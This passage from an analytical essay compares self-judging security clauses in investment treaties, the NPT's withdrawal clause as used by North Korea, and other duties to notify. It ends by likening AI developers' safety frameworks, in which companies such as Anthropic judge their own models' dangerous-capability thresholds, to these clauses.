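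In ICSID's *Riverside Coffee, LLC v. Republic of Nicaragua* (2025), Riverside argued that Colombia's footnote made the Colombian clause "super" self-judging, and that a clause without the footnote was not self-judging at all. The arbitrators disagreed, holding that the words "it considers necessary" let Nicaragua decide what was necessary and that a tribunal could not second-guess that decision later. Nicaragua accepted that the tribunal could still review its good faith, so the arbitrators did not have to answer the American objection.

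Riverside also tried to avoid the exception through the treaty's most-favoured-nation clause, which promises investors treatment as good as investors from any other country receive. Nicaragua's investment treaties with Russia and Switzerland had no such exception, and Riverside wanted the same terms. Seda had tried a similar argument with a Swiss treaty and lost. The Riverside tribunal rejected the argument because the exception begins "Nothing in this Agreement", so it overrides the rest of the treaty, including the most-favoured-nation clause.

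### Timely notice and a plausible link

The arbitrators set out a test of good faith in two parts (paragraph 271):

- The state must have invoked the exception "in due time", so that the other parties and their investors know that the treaty does not apply to the measures.
- The measures must be reasonably or plausibly related to the security interest that the state claims.

Nicaragua's order to the police passed both parts of the test. It was a plausible response to nationwide violence, and the invasion of the farm was connected to that violence. Nobody in the government had mentioned the treaty at the time, but the tribunal accepted Ortega's announcement of the order in a nationally televised interview as sufficient notice.

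The clause protected Nicaragua only until the end of July 2018. Nicaragua itself argued that the unrest had subsided by then, and it had lifted the order to the police. The tribunal saw no plausible basis for claiming that national security was still at stake during the three years of talks that followed, even though the evidence suggested that the situation "remained generally tense" until the end of 2018.

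*Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment*, a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls this assessment especially stringent for a review that is supposed to be extremely lenient. The criticism has some merit, because the armed men who had threatened to fight for the land were still on it in August 2018, and a government could plausibly have worried that an eviction would restart the violence.

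Nicaragua had made the tribunal's job easier, however, by tying its security interest closely to the nationwide unrest. Colombia had named a decades-long struggle against organised crime with no foreseeable end. Governments may keep the clause's protection for longer if they describe their security interests in broader and more permanent terms, which gives them an unfortunate incentive to do so.

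### Does the treaty require notice?

The treaty's security exception does not mention notice. EJIL: Talk! points out that other treaties, such as the investment treaty between Japan and South Korea, require it, so drafters know how to include such a duty. Nicaragua cited the Seda award, in which the arbitrators had found no time limit in an almost identical clause. The Riverside tribunal still adopted its notice requirement, as part of the general duty to perform treaties in good faith.

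It drew on a 2016 award against India, in the CC/Devas case, under a clause that was not self-judging. The arbitrators held that a state cannot erase the effect of its earlier wrongful acts by invoking security later. This is a sensible rule about when protection begins, but it does not mean that a state whose measures were about security from the start loses its protection by failing to say so.

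A narrower requirement would have a better basis in the text. The exception covers measures that a state "considers" necessary, so the state must have held that view while it was applying them. If a government never mentions security until an investor sues, a tribunal can treat its silence as evidence that it held no such view. A record made at the time, like the French judge's memo in the Djibouti case, can show that a state was honest even if it notified nobody.

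The notice requirement did not affect the result in Riverside. Nicaragua satisfied it with a television interview, and its defence for the later period failed for lack of a plausible link. Colombia could have lost under a strict reading of the same requirement, because it waited more than five years to invoke the exception. But the seizure itself might have satisfied a reading as loose as the one applied to Nicaragua, since the prosecutors had relied on the site's origins in drug trafficking.

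### Why Riverside still lost

Nicaragua could not rely on the exception for the later period, so the tribunal had to decide whether the government's conduct in that period had breached the treaty's ordinary rules. According to EJIL: Talk!, the arbitrators found that Nicaragua had shown sufficient diligence in dealing with the occupation. Wolters Kluwer's *Riverside Coffee v. Nicaragua* confirms that they dismissed every claim.

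The treaty did not guarantee that nobody would invade the farm. A cautious government could reasonably negotiate with armed occupiers, and it did not need a security exception to defend that choice. In the Argentine cases, by contrast, how much the government had to pay depended largely on the security defence.

### Cases since, and cases still to come

Annulment is unlikely to settle either of the disputed points. An ICSID committee can annul an award only at the request of a party. Both governments won, so they have little reason to challenge the awards over the footnote in Colombia's case or the notice requirement the tribunal created in Nicaragua's. The investors have reasons to challenge their defeats, but the rulings on these two points went in their favour.

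Another tribunal went further in reviewing security decisions, but apparently under a treaty with no security exception. Wolters Kluwer's *National Security is Not a Blank Cheque* describes the claim of Qatar Pharma, a Qatari company that supplied medical products in Saudi Arabia until the 2017 embargo. The tribunal gave Saudi Arabia wide latitude over the embargo as a whole, but objected to the refusal of a permit that would have let the company continue, because Saudi Arabia had not substantiated any link between the company and terrorism. The tribunal also asked whether the refusal was proportionate, a question that neither the Seda nor the Riverside tribunal asked. The case therefore shows how much protection a government gives up when its treaty has no self-judging clause, but offers little guidance on interpreting one.

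Huawei's claim against Sweden could become more important. Sweden excluded the company from its 5G networks on security grounds, and Huawei sued in 2022 under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden. Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023) reports that the tribunal refused to hear Sweden's objections separately from the merits because the two were intertwined. The tribunal also said in a procedural ruling that Sweden's discretion over security under European Union law does not decide the case. No final award appears to be public.

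## North Korea's treaty withdrawal and other duties to notify and explain

Colombia and Nicaragua had to defend their security claims before arbitrators. A treaty that provides no tribunal can still require a state to announce and explain its decision, while leaving the decision itself to the state. *Legal opinion on general exceptions and security exceptions in investment agreements* (Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo, 2023) found that Japan's investment treaties often oblige the parties to inform each other when they invoke an exception. The most important such duty is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly all the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

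*What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, a post from the European Society of International Law, quotes the treaty's withdrawal clause, Article X, in full. A member may leave "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. This gives a state more freedom than GATT's security exception does, because the state also decides whether extraordinary events have occurred. The treaty names no court to hear disputes, but the state must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the events.

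### Three months less a day

North Korea was the first state to give notice that it would leave the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the treaty, had found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its nuclear material and asked to take samples at two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in early 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection", a power it had never used before, according to the International Peace Institute (2010). In March North Korea announced that it would withdraw in three months.

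North Korea's withdrawal notice cited a military exercise by the United States and South Korea, according to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*. It also cited the demand for inspections, which North Korea said relied on intelligence that the United States had fabricated. Most members of the Security Council found these reasons inadequate and seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty. China opposed this, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, which North Korea refused to do.

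The three months still mattered because the United States used them to negotiate. On 11 June 1993, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, North Korea suspended it. In October 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its existing nuclear facilities in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making weapons. The freeze on plutonium production lasted nearly a decade, although American officials believe North Korea was secretly enriching uranium for part of that time.

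This is the best evidence that a notice period can change a decision. If North Korea could have left overnight, the United States would have been bargaining with a state that no longer had any obligations under the treaty. North Korea's stated reasons probably helped too, since another government can offer to discuss a military exercise. But North Korea also learned that giving notice could bring it fuel and reactors. A White House spokesman later summed up its approach as "the worse they act, the more they get". So while a notice period gives others time to change a state's mind, a state that keeps the final decision can also use that time to extract concessions.

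### One day's notice

The 1994 agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium and after the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

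The argument is weak. A notice has to state the events that endanger the state, and the events of 1993 were ten years old. If a state could suspend its notice a day before it took effect and revive it at any time, it could then leave with a day's warning, and the three-month notice period would protect nobody. North Korea's best point was that a joint statement with the United States had recorded the suspension as lasting "as long as it deemed necessary", which made the suspension self-judging too. But the treaty's other members had not signed that statement, and the IAEA had never accepted North Korea's claim to a special status under the treaty.

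North Korea gave some reasons in a public statement when it announced its withdrawal for the second time, although Bunn and Rhinelander wrote in 2005 that it had apparently felt no need to. In the statement, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, North Korea accused the United States of trying to "stifle" the country and of using the IAEA as a tool. It used the treaty's own phrase, saying that its "supreme interests" were under serious threat, and said that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons". At a press conference reported in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2003), a correspondent asked its ambassador why a country with only peaceful plans needed to leave. He answered that the United States had made nuclear threats and added that his government would regard sanctions as a declaration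 of war.

Other governments counted the full three months, which gave them until 10 April. They did very little with the time, as the chronology in Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis as Pyongyang Vows To Avoid* (2003) shows:

- On 12 February the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining.
- On 19 February the Council passed the matter to a group of experts.
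- On 25 February the leaders of the non-aligned states "noted" the withdrawal, after North Korean diplomats had reportedly persuaded them not to ask for its reversal.
- On 26 February an American official said that North Korea had restarted its reactor.
- On 9 April the Council met in private. China and Russia had blocked a critical statement the day before, and the Council's president could report only that its members were concerned.

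The contrast with 1993 suggests that the length of the notice period matters less than whether anyone is willing to bargain or apply pressure during it. In 2003 North Korea insisted on bilateral talks with the United States, which refused them, and China opposed pressure through the UN Security Council.

North Korea's statement of reasons created a record that its conduct soon contradicted. On 6 April 2003 its foreign ministry said that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could prevent a war. It later said several times that it was making nuclear weapons, and it tested one in 2006. Anybody could compare these statements with its promise of January 2003, but the comparison had no legal effect because no institution had both the authority and the will to reject the withdrawal for bad faith.

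Nobody has settled whether North Korea left the treaty. The United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, issued no statement on its status, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*. Japan said in April 2003 that it did not recognize the withdrawal. The center's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still includes North Korea among the treaty's 191 members and describes its withdrawal as legally contested. According to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026), North Korea has conducted six nuclear tests and probably has dozens of warheads, and its UN envoy repeated in May 2026 that the treaty does not bind it.

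### What the Security Council was supposed to do

The drafters had expected more from the Security Council. They copied much of Article X from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, which let a state leave by notifying the other parties. In 1967 American and Soviet negotiators added requirements that a withdrawing state also notify the Council and state the events behind its decision. Brazil objected that these additions restricted the right to withdraw. The Soviet delegate agreed, but justified them by citing the Council's responsibility for peace.

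Bunn, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, and Rhinelander conclude from this history that the right to withdraw is conditional, and that the Council may delay or prohibit a withdrawal that threatens the peace. They are right about the Council's powers, but those powers come from the UN Charter. The Council would have them even if Article X did not mention the Council, and Article X does not make a withdrawal depend on its approval. The notice gives the Council time and information, but it cannot overcome a permanent member's veto, and the threat of a veto was enough to prevent stronger action in both 1993 and 2003.

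Several governments tried to strengthen the rule afterwards. Germany proposed barring states from withdrawing while they were violating the treaty. France wanted withdrawing states to remain responsible for earlier violations and to return nuclear material and equipment they had received as members. In 2009 the Council adopted part of these proposals in Resolution 1887. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the events the state described in it, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for past violations after it leaves. No state has given notice since, so the undertaking has not been tested.

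### Iran threatens but gives no notice

Of the remaining parties, Iran has come closest to withdrawing. IRNA's *Iran warns it may withdraw from N.P.T. if U.N. sanctions are reinstated* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Iran's UN ambassador wrote to the Security Council that Iran might start withdrawing under Article X if European governments brought back UN sanctions. The sanctions returned that September, but Iran stayed in the treaty. American and Israeli forces struck Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. A month into the second campaign, a member of Iran's parliament introduced a withdrawal bill. But Flatoff's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026) notes that Iran also submitted five working papers for the treaty's review conference that spring, which suggested that it still planned to take part.

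The threats continued in August and November. On 23 November 2026 the chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that members had prepared withdrawal bills and would pass them urgently once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026). These threats to give notice do not start the three-month notice period.

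The notice period may be one reason Iran has not left the treaty. Analysts interviewed for DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) argued that other governments would read notice of withdrawal as a step towards a bomb, which could lead to more economic pressure or further attacks. The three months would give Israel and the United States time to reconsider Iran's intentions before it was free of its obligations. Both countries attacked Iran while it was a member, so staying in does not guarantee its safety, but giving notice could make another attack more likely.

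This burden falls only on open withdrawal and does not discourage quiet non-compliance. Iran suspended inspectors' access by law in July 2025, and the IAEA could not verify where much of its 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. One of the analysts, Shahin Modarres, argued that Iran gains more from this ambiguity than it would from withdrawing. North Korea had also expelled inspectors before it gave notice. It is still probably better that Iran stays in the treaty, because as a member it has a duty to accept inspections, and other governments can call its refusal a breach.

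### Four other duties

Most duties to notify are weaker than Article X in one important respect, which is that the state may act first and explain afterwards.

| Duty | Deadline | What the state must report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the NPT (Article X) | Three months before leaving | The events that endanger its supreme interests | All members and the UN Security Council |
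| Self-defence (UN Charter, Article 51) | Immediately | The measures it has taken | UN Security Council |
| Suspending rights in an emergency (European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15) | None stated | The measures and the reasons for them | Secretary General of the Council of Europe |
| Trade measures for security (1982 GATT decision) | None | The measures, "to the fullest extent possible" | Other GATT members |
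| Extra health measures that significantly disrupt travel or trade (International Health Regulations, Article 43) | Within 48 hours of starting them | The measures and their health rationale | World Health Organization (WHO) |

A report made after the event can still serve as evidence, though it comes too late to delay anything, and in 1986 the ICJ used the absence of a report this way. The United States said that its operations against Nicaragua were part of the collective self-defence of Nicaragua's neighbours, but it had never reported them to the Security Council. The judges did not treat reporting as a condition of lawful self-defence under customary law, but they held that the absence of a report could help to show whether a state was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence. They also observed that the United States had made the same argument against another government in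 the Council.

This is a sensible use of the duty to report, because a government that believes it is under attack has good reason to say so. But it works less well once governments know that silence will count against them. A cautious government will then report every operation, so its reports will be weak evidence of what it believes.

### The Greek colonels' emergency

A duty to explain has much more force when somebody can reject the explanation. On 21 April 1967, about five weeks before an election, a group of army officers seized power in Greece. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend many rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A state that uses this exception must also explain why, but the clause does not include the words "it considers". Greece told the Council of Europe in early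 May that it was suspending rights, and gave its reasons in September. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which investigated such cases.

The new government said it had saved the country from a communist takeover, a constitutional crisis and a collapse of public order. In its report on the Greek Case in November 1969, the commission asked whether there had been an actual or imminent danger that affected the whole nation, threatened the organized life of the community and was too serious for ordinary powers. A majority found that Greece had not proved such a danger. The evidence did not show that a communist takeover was imminent, and there were signs that the army and police had not seriously expected one. The commission also found that Greece had explained itself too late, more than four months after it began suspending rights.

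Because the officers had stated their reasons, the complaining governments and the commission could check specific claims against what the Greek authorities had known in April 1967. But the commission could not make Greece restore the suspended rights. In December 1969 Greece announced it was leaving the Council of Europe, shortly before the other members could vote on suspending it, and the military government lasted until 1974. The commission's finding did isolate the government and deny it a legal excuse, which is more than North Korea's critics obtained from the Security Council.

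### How often do states comply?

The weakest of these duties is in the decision that GATT members adopted in 1982, after the Falklands embargo. Under it, governments "should" inform each other, but they may withhold any information whose disclosure they consider contrary to their essential security interests. The duty to explain a self-judged measure is therefore subject to a second self-judging clause. Nobody is assigned to examine what governments report, and without a full register of uses of the exception, nobody can calculate how many go unreported.

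Compliance is easier to measure under the International Health Regulations. A state may go beyond WHO's advice during an outbreak, but it must base its measures on scientific principles and the available evidence. If the measures significantly disrupt travel or trade, the state must also send WHO its reasons. WHO may ask the state to reconsider but cannot overrule it. At the end of January 2020, WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency and advised against restricting travel. By 7 February it had identified 72 states with travel restrictions, but only 23 of them had officially reported the restrictions.

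WHO had learned of the other 49 from the media and government announcements, so these states were hardly hiding what they did, but they had not sent the explanation. Some may have sent it later, and a government facing a new disease has more urgent work than writing to WHO. But the deadline was 48 hours, and missing it carried no penalty. The consequences were little worse for France when it failed to give Djibouti its reasons, since the ICJ only declared the breach. The lack of consequences matters more here than self-judging language, because the health regulations set objective conditions and most of these states still did not explain themselves on time.

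### When reasons become boilerplate

Governments that do report soon learn what wording is enough. North Korea's 2003 statement closely followed the wording of Article X, and a state can announce in a letter of a few lines that it is acting in self-defence against an armed attack. A sceptic could conclude that such duties produce paperwork and make a bad decision look respectable, which is close to the truth for the 2003 withdrawal.

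The problem is smaller where the rule requires facts that others can check. The health regulations require scientific information as well as a rationale, and North Korea had to name events in its 1993 notice, so it cited a particular exercise and a particular demand for inspections. Negotiators could respond to those more readily than to a bare reference to supreme interests. A stated reason can also constrain a government more than it intended, as Nicaragua found in the Riverside Coffee case once the unrest it had cited subsided.

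Requiring more detail has a drawback, since a government may have a sound reason that it cannot publish. The French judge who withheld intelligence documents from Djibouti was in roughly that position, and the ICJ asked only for a brief explanation. A confidential report to a body that can ask questions would avoid much of this problem. The Security Council can already meet in private, as it did on 9 April 2003, but its members could not agree on what to ask of North Korea.

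## How the wording of a clause divides the decision: the cases compared

Most of the clauses described so far let outsiders reject some parts of a state's decision and leave the rest to the state. The rows below are ordered by how much the state decides, from least to most.

| Clause | Trigger | Interest | Necessity | Final word | Standard of review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary necessity | Court | Court | Court | Court | Strict conditions | Hungary's plea failed (1997) |
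| US treaties with Nicaragua and Iran | None | Court | Court | Court | Full review | American defence failed (1986, 2003, 2023) |
| US–Argentina investment treaty | None | Tribunal | Tribunal | Tribunal | Full review, by differing tests | Argentina partly or mostly excused in two of five main cases |
| Whaling convention, Article VIII | Court (research purpose) | None | Japan sets the catch, Court checks it | Court | Reasonable for the stated aims | Japan lost (2014) |
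| World trade security exceptions (war or emergency) | Panel | State, in good faith | State | Panel | Plausibility | Russia won (2019), Saudi Arabia partly lost (2020), United States lost twice (2022) |
| France–Djibouti treaty | None | France, from the treaty's list | France | Court | Good faith | France's refusal upheld (2008) |
| US–Central America trade agreement | None | State | State | Tribunal | Timely notice and a plausible link | Nicaragua covered until July 2018 only (2025) |
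| US–Colombia trade agreement, with footnote | None | State | State | Tribunal, despite the footnote | Plausibility | Colombia won (2024) |
| France's reservation to ICJ jurisdiction | None | State | Not required | State | None | Norway used it to end the case (1957) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | State | State | Not required | State | None | North Korea's exit still disputed |

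Where a treaty said "it considers", no court or tribunal in these cases decided for itself whether a measure was necessary. But a tribunal that could hear the dispute always kept the final decision. France's reservation ended a case without review, but neither government had challenged the reservation.

### Seven disputes and ten decisions

Leaving aside the European Union's own courts, international judges and arbitrators have reviewed the use of an express self-judging clause in at least seven disputes:

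- They upheld it for France, Russia and Colombia.
- They rejected it in part for Saudi Arabia and Nicaragua.
- They rejected it entirely for the United States, over its metal tariffs and over its labels for Hong Kong goods.

Four countries each obtained a report on the metal tariffs, so a count of decisions gives five complete rejections out of ten.

Both American defences failed on the triggering condition, because the panels found no emergency. Saudi Arabia and Nicaragua failed at a later stage, because part of their conduct had no plausible link to the security interest they claimed. No government lost because it described its interest too vaguely or because its measure was unnecessary.

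A trigger therefore seems to restrain governments more than good-faith review does. No government lost completely under a clause without a trigger. But this pattern rests on very few cases, and the defendant in both complete defeats was the United States, which mainly argued that no one could review its decision.

These seven disputes cannot show how often governments abuse self-judging clauses. Victims choose which measures to challenge, some governments settle, and a government with a hopeless excuse may never invoke the clause. The decisions are also not independent, because later tribunals borrowed the plausibility test from the 2019 panel.

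In this sample, Russia, the United States (twice) and Colombia argued that their clause put the decision beyond review, and they lost that argument every time. But no government has yet lost anything as a result of these rejections, so nobody knows whether a government would obey a binding ruling that rejected its judgment of its security.

### One promise with four exceptions

Suppose two countries promise not to restrict vaccine exports to each other, and agree that an arbitrator will hear any dispute. They could write the exception in four ways:

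- Objective: "During an epidemic in its territory, a party may impose export restrictions that are necessary to protect public health."
- Mixed: "During an epidemic in its territory, a party may impose export restrictions that it considers necessary to protect public health."
- Wholly self-judging: "A party may impose export restrictions whenever it considers that an epidemic makes them necessary."
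- Reinforced: the wholly self-judging text, plus "No tribunal may review a decision to invoke this exception, on any ground, including good faith."

The reinforced text resembles India's recent practice. India's 2018 investment treaty with Belarus bars any review of a security decision, not only review of its merits, and lets a state invoke the exception after arbitration has begun.

Now suppose an honest government faces a measles outbreak, with 6,000 recorded cases in a month. Officials estimate that the country will run out of vaccine in five weeks, so the government stops all vaccine exports for three months. The estimate turns out to be too pessimistic, and halving exports would have been enough.

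In the other case there is no outbreak. The government stops exports to force the buyer to pay more, and announces that it fears an epidemic.

Under the objective text, the honest government could lose, because an arbitrator might hold that it should have halved exports, much as the CMS tribunal held Argentina liable partly because economists could name other policies. An arbitrator who considered only what the government knew at the time would probably excuse it, but the dishonest government would lose under either approach.

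The mixed text protects the honest government from being judged in hindsight, because the outbreak is documented and the ban is a plausible response. The dishonest government still loses, and the arbitrator can decide quickly without investigating its motives, because there was no epidemic.

The honest government also wins under the wholly self-judging text, but the dishonest one now has a chance. The arbitrator must ask whether the dishonest government really believed that an epidemic made the ban necessary. That government could point to a few cases across the border or a warning from one of its own scientists, while the evidence about prices remains in its files.

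Both governments win under the reinforced text, and the buyer can only protest or retaliate.

On these facts, the mixed text is clearly the best of the four, but it has a drawback when danger takes a form the drafters did not foresee. If an epidemic were a week away from the border, an honest government would have to wait for it to arrive or break its promise, whereas the wholly self-judging text would let the government act at once.

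### When the mixed design fails

The mixed design, which GATT's security exception also uses, lets reviewers check the facts and leaves policy to the government. It works badly if the triggering condition is vague. "Epidemic" might include ordinary winter flu, and WTO panels have already disagreed about how grave an "emergency in international relations" must be.

The countries could replace "epidemic" with a number of cases per week, but this would help only if someone other than the exporter could check the count. A health ministry that runs all the tests could report enough cases whenever its government wanted to claim an epidemic. In the Russian case, by contrast, UN resolutions and foreign sanctions established the emergency independently of Russia.

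The rules of proof can make this problem worse. International law generally presumes that states act in good faith, so one could argue that the complaining state should have to prove bad faith. Schill and Briese reject this idea because a complaining state can rarely obtain the evidence, especially on security matters. When they wrote in 2009, no international tribunal had adopted the idea.

A government can use a real emergency as a pretext even when the clause's trigger is precise and public. Suppose the measles outbreak is real, but the exporter stops shipments only to raise the price. The exporter would probably still win, because the outbreak occurred and the ban is a plausible way to protect public health. To detect the pretext, the arbitrator would have to examine how the exporter made its decision.

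### Borrowing from administrative law

Schill and Briese propose that tribunals do this by borrowing from domestic administrative law. The English tests that Taylor applied to states have counterparts in other countries. American courts set aside a decision if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. French courts review technical decisions more lightly than expropriations. German courts ask, among other things, whether the agency used its discretion at all and whether it treated like cases alike. In all these countries, judges mainly examine how officials reached a decision and avoid replacing it with their own.

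An international tribunal would first separate the self-judging parts of a clause from the parts it could decide itself. On the self-judging parts, it would ask whether the government had investigated the facts properly, understood the law, followed the right procedure and considered only relevant matters. The government would also have to give its reasons.

In the vaccine case, the arbitrator would ask to see the stock estimate and check whether prices had influenced the decision. The honest government would pass with its five-week estimate on file, even though the estimate was wrong. A government whose file contained only letters about prices would fail, even during a real outbreak.

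This is a stricter test than plausibility, and it might have changed some results. Judge Keith asked similar questions about France's refusal to help Djibouti and found that France had fallen short. Russia explained so little that it could easily have lost under this test.

The main objection to such close review is that governments will respond with reinforced clauses, in line with the warning in *Self-Judgment in International Law*. They would have some reason to, because a review of procedure can become a review of policy. Schill and Briese themselves suggest that a trade panel should consider whether "clearly less restrictive and equally effective measures" were manifestly available. That comes close to judging necessity, which the 2019 panel left to Russia. The LG&E tribunal went further, remarking that good-faith review would "not significantly differ" from the full review it had given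 Argentina.

The evidence that governments react this way is mixed. India has put its stronger text into its new investment treaties since 2018, but the United States stopped using its "shall find" footnote in 2007 (Sauvant, Ong and colleagues, 2016, *The rise of self-judging essential security interest clauses in international investment agreements*). The United States may have thought the footnote unnecessary, since it maintains that "it considers" already rules out review.

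National courts can usually order an agency to hand over its file, but an international tribunal can do little if a state refuses. It can treat the refusal as a sign of bad faith, but that would be unfair to a government with genuine secrets. The proposal therefore works better for vaccine stocks than for intelligence reports. For subjects that outsiders can examine, it is the best available way to give good faith a definite meaning, provided tribunals do not consider whether less restrictive alternatives existed.

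Ma (2019), in *International Investment and National Security Review*, rejects good-faith review as ambiguous and open to abuse. Ma proposes instead that a state compensate foreign investors harmed by its self-judged security measures. Applied to vaccines, this rule would make it expensive to use security as a pretext, but a government with an honest security concern would also have to pay.

The tribunal in Colombia's case awarded no compensation. Ong (2025), in *Challenging the invocation of national security interests in international arbitration*, objects that the tribunal required "clear and unequivocal language" for a clause to exclude review but not for it to exclude compensation. The objection is somewhat persuasive, since a clause that permits a measure does not obviously excuse the state from paying for it.

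### How common each type is

Most investment treaties have no self-judging clause, but these clauses became much more common after 2000. Sauvant and colleagues examined 1,861 treaties concluded before early 2016 and found self-judging security clauses in 222 of them, or 12 per cent. The share among newly signed treaties rose from almost zero in 2000 to more than 60 per cent in 2015.

Of the 222 clauses, 190 were self-judging without conditions or reinforcement. Another 17 added a condition, such as a ban on arbitrary measures, and only 15 had the reinforcing footnote. The clauses also differed in scope. In 127 treaties they covered essential security interests in general, and in 95 they covered only specific subjects, such as secret information or wartime measures.

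In *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche*, Bahmaei and Sabzevari (2022) report 148 investment agreements with self-judging security clauses since 2005. Their total is lower than the 2016 one, probably because they left out earlier treaties and relied on a single database. They also describe the footnote as exclusively American practice, although Australia and South Korea used one in 2014.

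UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, counts 3,369 investment agreements, at least 44 of them signed in 2025 (*International investment agreements database update*, 2026). Most date from the 1990s and 2000s, and governments usually add new agreements without replacing old ones. Nadakavukaren and Polanco Lazo note that security exceptions of any kind were long uncommon outside American investment treaties, which means many older agreements probably have none.

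The mixed design is the most widespread in trade, because GATT's exception binds every WTO member. *Security Exception Clauses under Free Trade Agreements* (Sekine, 2023) identifies 13 American trade agreements, with 20 countries, that list no triggers and leave the whole decision to the state. Ten major agreements without the United States copy or incorporate GATT's text, some with small changes. A few agreements that Singapore and Peru have signed follow the American model.

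A treaty can also combine designs. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement, follows GATT in its general exception but leaves some security decisions about electronic commerce to each state. As Sekine explains, an exception covers only duties under its own treaty, so the exception in the American agreement with South Korea could not excuse a tariff's breach of GATT.

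UNCTAD's *The reform of international investment agreements* (2025) found that 43 per cent of investment treaties concluded between 2020 and 2024 have no investor–state arbitration, which leaves investors no tribunal in which to challenge a government's decision. If such a treaty contains a self-judging clause, only another government can contest the clause's use, and only if that government is willing to take up the investor's cause.

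## AI developers deciding whether their own models cross a threshold

In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which model capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind also have frameworks. The developer itself usually decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, much as a state decides what "it considers" necessary under a self-judging clause.

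A framework starts with a threshold, which is a written description of a capability. The lowest threshold in Anthropic's current framework is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The developer then tests its models for signs of that ability. It can't have people try to make such weapons with a model's help, so it relies on indirect evidence, such as how well the model answers specialists' questions. If the developer concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the framework requires safeguards, which in this case include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests) and protection against theft of the model.

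Test results alone do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model might answer nearly every exam question about viruses and still be little help in a laboratory, or it might score poorly because the testers prompted it badly. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will be decisive. Someone at the company has to weigh the results and decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

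### Who decides at Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since 8 July 2026 leaves nearly every decision to people inside the company. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of carrying out the policy. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
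| Whether a risk assessment is adequate, and whether to continue development or deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff comment first; the board and the trust hear afterwards |
| Whether to continue, when the case rests largely on the risks competitors already pose | The same two officers | The board and the trust must approve |
| What the policy means | Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named |
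| Which outsiders review a risk report | The company | The trust must approve |
| Whether to change the policy | Board, on a proposal from the same two officers | The board consults the trust |

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research counts as met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. The safeguards therefore apply only once the company makes that determination, even if a model has already crossed the threshold. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot change the result. Anthropic also commissions a third-party check about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

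The company has some real internal checks. At least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, so a plainly dishonest determination would be hard to hide. The trust also has more power than its consulting role suggests. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for its planned public share offering, the trust generally elects a majority of the board. Trustees could eventually replace directors who approved a bad change to the policy. But a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes for the other directors, and one founder, chief executive Dario Amodei, is also one of the two officers who make the determinations.

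Anthropic must publish an amended policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without warning outsiders. The company has amended the policy often, sometimes to relax a rule it had just failed to meet. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, which is believable.

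The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now separates its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the stronger promise. The company also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate.

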